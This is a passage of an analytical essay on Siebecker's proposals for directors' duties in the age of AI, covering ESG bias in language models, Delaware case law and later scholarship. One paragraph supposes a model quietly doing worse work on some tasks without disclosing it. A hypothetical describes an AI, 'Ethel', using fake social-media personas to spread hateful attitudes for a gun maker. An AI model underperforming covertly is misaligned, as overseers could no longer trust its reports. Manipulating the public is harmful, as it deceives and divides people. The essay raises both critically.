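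The same technology can help a company say whatever keeps investors calm, as Siebecker anticipates. He describes messages that companies could tailor to each individual "to best assure investor comfort and confidence", and a loop in which investors' software reacts to what companies publish and companies adjust their wording in response.

Both halves of that loop now exist. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2026) cites research showing that companies draft public filings with language models and that investors use the same kind of model to interpret news and come up with trades. One of the cited studies found that trading volume falls when ChatGPT is down. Companies have an obvious reason to word their filings so that models interpret them favorably, though this research does not show that they do.

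Li and Yu also have evidence that language models can shift professional opinion even when nobody is trying to persuade. They used detection software to search more than 36,000 stock analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 for AI-written text. After analysts began using language models, they became more optimistic than their peers about companies with high environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. They became slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores, so the change was not a general rise in optimism. These analysts may have been changing their views for other reasons, but the pattern matches the leanings that the same paper measures in the models themselves.

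Siebecker worries most about politics, where the evidence is thinner. Anschuetz cites a survey by McAfee, a computer security company, in which 63 percent of people said they had seen a political deepfake in the 60 days before the 2024 US presidential election. Nearly half of those said it had some influence on their vote. But McAfee has an interest in people worrying about deepfakes, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the survey is better evidence that deepfakes were common than that they influenced votes.

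### Catching wrongdoing

Siebecker says AI compliance tools are "rapidly becoming more sophisticated, accurate, and cost-effective", but he gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of them. His sources include a Deloitte paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is a Game Changer for Risk Management*, and a *Forbes* contributor who predicted that AI would help "expose lies and identify deception".

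Because wrongdoing is rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. If a company makes a million payments a year and 100 of them are bribes, software that catches 90 percent of the bribes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest payments would flag 90 bribes and 9,999 honest payments. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, and checking all the alerts at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours.

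The checking could still be worth paying for. At $100 an hour it would cost about $500,000, while Caremark's kickbacks cost the company roughly $250 million. If the software cut the yearly chance of such a loss by just one percentage point, it would be worth $2.5 million a year, before the cost of the software. But this estimate depends on the error rates, and a board that relied on forecasts of market growth would not have them. The cost-benefit review Siebecker wants from directors would therefore have to begin with a trial on the company's own records.

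Software like this could also increase directors' legal risk. Since *Stone v. Ritter*, directors have been liable if they consciously ignore warnings, and the software produces thousands of them. Most would never reach the board, but a shareholder's lawyer could later find one that should have. A nervous board might prefer to keep its auditors and hotline, which already satisfy the law. This supports Siebecker's complaint that present duties "almost encourage willful ignorance".

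### Can managers steer it?

Siebecker traces bias in AI to prejudiced people who build the systems or supply their data, and he warns that it can grow as the systems develop. He also asks whether human decisions can properly constrain AI as it becomes more autonomous. But his remedy is to give managers a legal reason to "shepherd" the technology, which assumes that they can control it.

Li and Yu found that AI may not do what the article expects. They told ten models to answer as the manager of a stock portfolio, then gave them a survey that real portfolio managers had taken. A third of the real managers would not accept any loss of return for environmental or social improvements, but none of the models chose that answer. In a second survey, private investors expected ESG portfolios to return 5.2 percent a year and the market as a whole to return 7.1 percent. The models' answers were 6.6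 and 6.8 percent, respectively, and varied far less.

A board that consulted these models would conclude that its shareholders care more about the environment, and agree with each other more, than they do. This error would favor Siebecker's argument, but a board that relied on it would not meet his requirement that directors assess shareholders' interests competently. A check for racial or gender prejudice would not detect the error. The board also could not correct it simply by discounting the answers, because in the money games the simulated people were more selfish than real people.

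Biased answers can at least be checked against a survey. If a model did worse work on some tasks and did not disclose it, that would be harder to notice. Directors who rely on AI for compliance reviews would need a way to check the work that does not depend on the model's own account.

### Software on the board

Siebecker's two examples of AI in senior management are weaker than he makes them sound. He says that Vital, an algorithm with observer status on a Hong Kong firm's board, voted on all the firm's investment decisions and that people credited it with saving the firm from bankruptcy. His source for the rescue is an article called *Why Everyone in the Boardroom Needs AI*, and the passage he quotes does not say who gave Vital the credit. His main text also misnames the firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, as Deep Market Ventures. Anschuetz, writing for his own university, says Vital is no longer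 in use and "may have been merely a publicity stunt".

His other example is Alicia T, which he describes as a fully voting member of the management team at Tieto, a Nordic technology company. In an October 2016 press release, which he quotes in a footnote, Tieto said it had appointed Alicia T to the leadership team of one new unit, for data-driven businesses. That team is far below the board of directors. Neither system was legally a director, and Siebecker acknowledges that the law did not allow Vital to become one.

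He also cites a prediction in a June 2015 McKinsey article that "distributed autonomous corporations" would develop within three to five years and pursue set objectives without direct human supervision. That period ended in 2020. In his more recent comments to Anschuetz, Siebecker still speaks of AI entities starting "to occupy managerial and potentially ownership roles". Companies may yet appoint AI entities to such roles, but Vital and Alicia T are poor evidence that companies have begun to do so.

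## How have scholars, courts and Siebecker himself responded?

Legal scholars have written a good deal about AI and company boards since 2019, but they seem to have made little use of Siebecker's article. The clearest later citation is in his own *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech* (Siebecker 2023), which mentions the article in one footnote to support the idea that AI might help directors make "more reflective and arguably humane" decisions.

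Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, ask nearly the same question as Siebecker but do not cite him, although he took his account of Vital partly from a blog post by Möslein. Zhao, in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, proposes a similar duty, also without citing him. Bruner's *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* (2020) does not mention him in any of its 175 footnotes. These scholars neither accept nor reject encapsulated trust, so their work should not be read as a reply to him. Other authors may well have cited him in passing.

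Siebecker was not the first to connect the business judgment rule with technology. His 2019 article cites, in a footnote, a 2018 paper by Nizan Geslevich Packin with "Technology Judgment Rule" in its title.

### Should directors have to use AI?

Helleringer and Möslein think existing law will come to require boards to use AI. Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they make a decision without being reasonably informed. AI can analyse far more data than people can, so as it becomes cheaper and more common, a board that decides without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. They call this the "AI judgment rule". A board could still conclude that some information costs more than it is worth, but a court could review how the board weighed the cost against the value.

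This is very close to Siebecker's prediction about gross negligence, but it doesn't depend on his weakest premise, that shareholders' moral preferences matter. Helleringer and Möslein mostly have in mind information about markets, strategy and risk, which everyone agrees a board needs. However, their rule would do little to make companies more humane, since a board could be well informed and still use AI to squeeze its suppliers.

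Their evidence that AI improves decisions is thin. They write that data-driven marketing gave Coca-Cola a 189 percent uplift in sales, which can't be true of the company as a whole, because its sales would have nearly tripled. They are more convincing about AI's limits. Predictions need relevant past data, which a board facing an unprecedented geopolitical crisis doesn't have. Even in hiring executives, they report, 70 percent of the variation in performance remains unexplained. They say software is good at solving well-defined problems but weak at deciding which problems to solve. Siebecker cares most about whose interests a company should serve, which is a matter of deciding which problems to solve.

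Zhao, a professor at Nottingham Law School, proposes requiring directors to ask an AI system for options and disclose how they responded. The system would discard poor options, and the directors would choose among the rest. The duty might apply only to listed companies, or only to certain decisions, such as those about natural resources, and a public authority could enforce it.

Disclosure would be a useful addition to Siebecker's proposal. Shareholders in the clothing company could read that the software had recommended the raise for suppliers' workers, and why the directors had refused. But I worry that the system could filter out the raise at the start because it loses $20 million a year. The directors would then never have to consider it, and would have no refusal to disclose.

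Zhao concedes that the data could be expensive and that directors might defer too much to the software and lose some of their own skills. He is less cautious about ethics, finding it "practically impossible to imagine an AI that would develop an immoral habit", though he notes in a footnote that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool because it was biased against women. He also warns that AI may favour whoever pays for it, which he takes to mean the shareholders.

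*Do We Need a Digital Corporate Law?* suggests that directors could breach the duty of care by failing to use AI on complex and important matters. It also considers a new duty to take reasonable care in selecting, validating and overseeing AI systems. If both duties applied, shareholders could sue directors for ignoring AI or for trusting it too readily.

### Who controls the tools?

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche object to comparing perfect machines with fallible people. They argue that technology does not solve the central problem of corporate governance, conflicts of interest, because people inside the company choose and control the software, and any conflicts they have will affect how it works. In the short version, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), they warn that technology could make it even easier for managers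 to pursue their own agendas.

Their opening example is Wells Fargo, which admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, at a total cost of more than $4.5 billion. Software might have caught this, but it might also have missed it if the executives who benefited from the sales figures had decided what the software monitored.

The same problem would arise with a tool for listening to shareholders. A chief executive whose bonus depends on earnings could use it to ask, "Would you accept a lower return to raise suppliers' pay?" One who wanted to raise suppliers' pay could ask, "Should the people who make our clothes earn a living wage?" Either executive could then tell a court that they had consulted shareholders.

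Siebecker could accept nearly all of this, since he also thinks the tools could do harm without the right duties, but he differs from Enriques and Zetzsche on the remedy. They want board committees to oversee the technology and companies to disclose how they govern it, and they argue against regulating the technology itself. I think Siebecker's standard would need something like their disclosure rule, because a court would have to know who wrote the questions to judge whether a board had consulted its shareholders competently.

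Bruner argues that policy on these technologies needs "a normative conception of corporate purpose external to the technology itself". This supports the objection that information about shareholders' values is not relevant to a board just because it is easy to get. Siebecker did at least have such a conception in 2019, namely encapsulated trust.

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether directors may delegate to an AI they do not understand when the law expects their own judgment. Under Siebecker's duty, directors who couldn't explain how the software had produced its conclusions about the shareholders would struggle to show that they had weighed the shareholders' interests themselves.

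### What courts and legislators have done

Delaware's courts have become somewhat more willing to let oversight claims go ahead, but not for Siebecker's reasons. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court said that directors must make a good faith effort to monitor a company's "central compliance risks", as Helleringer and Möslein quote it. In 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a McDonald's case that officers also have oversight duties.

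These rulings weaken one of Siebecker's arguments. In *Revitalizing Corporate Governance for the Quantum Age*, a Just Security essay setting out his newer proposals, he writes that courts have consistently deferred to boards with formal compliance structures, even superficial ones. He gives Enron, Volkswagen and Boeing as examples of boards whose systems existed on paper but failed. But in 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss an oversight claim against Boeing's directors over the two crashes of the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The court faulted the board for having no committee or regular process of its own for aircraft safety, which a board can fix without AI. Volkswagen is a German company, so Delaware's rules did not apply to its board.

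Courts have offered little support for Siebecker's position on shareholders' moral preferences. In a 2023 case about Disney's opposition to a Florida law on teaching about sexual orientation, Will refused a shareholder's demand for internal records. She treated the company's response as a business judgment and accepted that directors could consider employees' concerns, on the usual ground that doing so can build long-term value. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm it did to other companies in its shareholders' portfolios. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. The case concerned financial interests rather than moral preferences, but a court that won't make directors consider shareholders' investments in other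 companies seems unlikely to make them consider shareholders' concern for garment workers.

Delaware's legislature has moved the other way. In 2025, Senate Bill 21 protected more transactions that involve conflicts of interest and limited the records shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and materials given to the board. Shareholders suing under Siebecker's standards would need to show which tools and warnings the directors had ignored, but those records would not normally include an alert that never left the compliance department.

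Helleringer and Möslein describe their rule on directors' own use of AI as a "foreseeable evolution" and cite no case in which a court has applied it.

Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, has since looked beyond directors' duties to policy measures on AI. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the journal that published Siebecker's, argues that society can draw for these measures on its long experience of companies developing technologies that can do both great good and massive harm. Siebecker had been wary of legislation because technology changes faster than the law. Strine would presumably reply that companies seeking profit behave as they have before, even when the technology is new.

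### Siebecker turns to politics

Siebecker's next articles on AI were much gloomier. In *The Incompatibility of Artificial Intelligence and Citizens United* (2022), he asks whether companies should keep broad rights of political speech if AI increasingly decides what they say. His 2023 summary describes an imaginary gun maker, Fun Guns, whose sales have fallen because of limits on online advertising. Fun Guns hires a consulting firm whose AI, Ethel, predicts that racism, nationalism, distrust of the media and fear of government will increase gun sales. Ethel builds a profile of each consumer and uses fake people on social media to spread those attitudes, without ever mentioning the company's products.

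Encapsulated trust would be a weak defence against Ethel because, as in the Amazon case, most of the people harmed are not shareholders. Siebecker's 2022 answer is to limit companies' constitutional rights, which would protect the public whatever the shareholders wanted.

However, Siebecker overstates how far AI has already taken over companies. In the 2023 summary, he writes that AI systems can already own and run businesses with no effective human supervision. Zhao describes this as a disputed reading of the law. Shawn Bayern argues that New York's limited liability company statute would allow a company with no human members, but Matthew Scherer replies that courts would not interpret it that way. Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human.

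In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, Siebecker (2024) returns to directors' duties but interprets them through the philosopher Jürgen Habermas instead of Hardin. Habermas's discourse theory concerns the rules that make a discussion fair and its results legitimate. For companies, according to Siebecker's summary, these rules would let people express ideas independently, give those affected a fair part in decisions, require respect for different views and allow everyone to change their minds. Siebecker had already used Habermas in 2010. Habermas's theory suits his democratic aims better than Hardin's does, because a garment worker could claim a part in the discussion without owning a share. But he still wants managers to use AI mainly to understand "actual shareholder preferences", so it is unclear how much influence she would have.

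By January 2025 Siebecker was also asking for new laws and regulations. *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (Siebecker, 2025) proposes eight principles, covering ethical use, human autonomy, transparency, adaptability, innovation, privacy, stakeholder engagement and international cooperation. Some details are concrete, such as regular audits for bias, advisory committees of stakeholders and controlled settings in which companies could test new systems. But he does not rank the principles, and they can conflict. If a retailer wanted to use customers' private messages to build a better product, the innovation principle would count in favour and the privacy principle against.

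Siebecker also takes the opacity of AI more seriously than he did in 2019. If nobody can tell how a system reached a decision, he writes, stakeholders cannot judge whether the directors acted responsibly. This is also a problem for encapsulated trust, which requires the person who trusts to be able to assess the other's motives.

### From gross negligence to tech-enabled diligence

In "Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law", Siebecker again makes a proposal to the courts, this time a narrower one, which he summarises in *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI* (2026). "Reasonable tech-enabled diligence" would sometimes require directors to show that they had used or considered the advanced tools reasonably available to them, or had a sound reason not to. "Proactive oversight" would require them to engage with reports from their monitoring systems and respond to credible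 warnings.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for decisions | Gross negligence, which AI would make easier to prove | Reasonable tech-enabled diligence |
| Test for oversight | "Utter failure", which would come to include refusing worthwhile tools | Proactive oversight |
| What directors must learn | What shareholders actually want | What the company's data show about its risks |
| Why they must learn it | Trust requires it | Better tools exist, and directors have biases |
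| What protects them | Evidence that they competently tried to learn and weigh shareholders' preferences | Safe harbours for good-faith use of technology |

Quantum computing adds little to Siebecker's argument. He expects it to let boards simulate complicated strategies once it is commercially viable, but a duty to consider widely available tools would not cover it until then. He relies more on psychology, arguing that directors are overconfident, defer to management and discount bad news, and that software can make these failings harder to ignore. For example, a predictive model might show that a plan depends on unrealistic assumptions.

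The new version is easier to defend because it no longer depends on courts deciding that ordinary inattention is grossly negligent, or on figures for socially responsible investing. It is also more flexible, and a small private firm would not need the same systems as a multinational. Directors would not be liable just because an AI failed to predict some harm. They would have substantial protection if they tried in good faith to understand the technology, sought expert advice, adopted reasonable monitoring and documented their discussions.

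But Siebecker concedes a lot by making this change. In 2019, he thought the spread of AI would almost certainly make boards' indifference grossly negligent under the existing test. AI has spread, and he now asks courts to replace the test. He had also said courts could adopt his ideas without much change to existing doctrine. That is hard to say of his new proposal, which would lower the standard for both duties he discusses.

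Siebecker's safe harbours could bring back a problem he criticises in the Just Security essay, that directors can escape liability by reading summaries, consulting advisers and holding brief meetings. A board could meet much of his new standard by hiring a consultant, buying a monitoring system and keeping good minutes. He suggests that directors should also audit their tools periodically, which would help if the auditors were independent of the managers who chose the tools.

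Neither essay mentions the charter waiver, which would protect directors whether the test of care is gross negligence or ordinary reasonableness. Lowering the standard for oversight liability could even backfire. Oversight claims escape the waiver because shareholders have to prove bad faith. If a court held directors liable for merely unreasonable oversight, the claim would look like one for carelessness, which the waiver could excuse. Siebecker's best way around this is a suggestion in the Just Security essay that ignoring significant alerts should weigh heavily when a court assesses good faith. That would keep the claim within the duty of loyalty, but shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

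Siebecker cites *Smith v. Van Gorkom* as an example of corporate law adapting to new conditions. The example is discouraging for him because Delaware's legislature responded to that decision by allowing the waiver. Senate Bill 21 makes a similar response easy to imagine if courts adopted his new standards.

Siebecker does not mention encapsulated trust in either essay, and he now treats moral preferences mostly as information about risk. He argues that harm to workers, customers or the environment is often an early warning of harm to the company, and that boards should examine data on matters such as stakeholders' sentiment and environmental impact. He still says the law should reflect what shareholders care about, but he emphasizes investors who think social and environmental performance affects a company's results.

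Under Siebecker's 2019 standard, the clothing company's board would have breached its duty by refusing the raise without asking shareholders. Under the 2026 standard, it could refuse if it analysed its data on turnover and faulty garments and found that the raise would cost $20 million a year more than it saved. The holders of 55 million shares who wanted the raise anyway would then have much weaker grounds for complaint.

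Suppose the software also estimated a 10 percent chance each year that a scandal over low pay would cost the company $300 million. The expected loss would be $30 million a year, so the raise would be worth giving if it removed more than two-thirds of that risk. Will could approve of this reasoning, because the board would be helping workers for the sake of long-term value. But the board would help them only to the extent that their poverty might cost the company money. Workers at a supplier that journalists were unlikely to visit would get no raise, even if most shareholders would gladly have paid for one.
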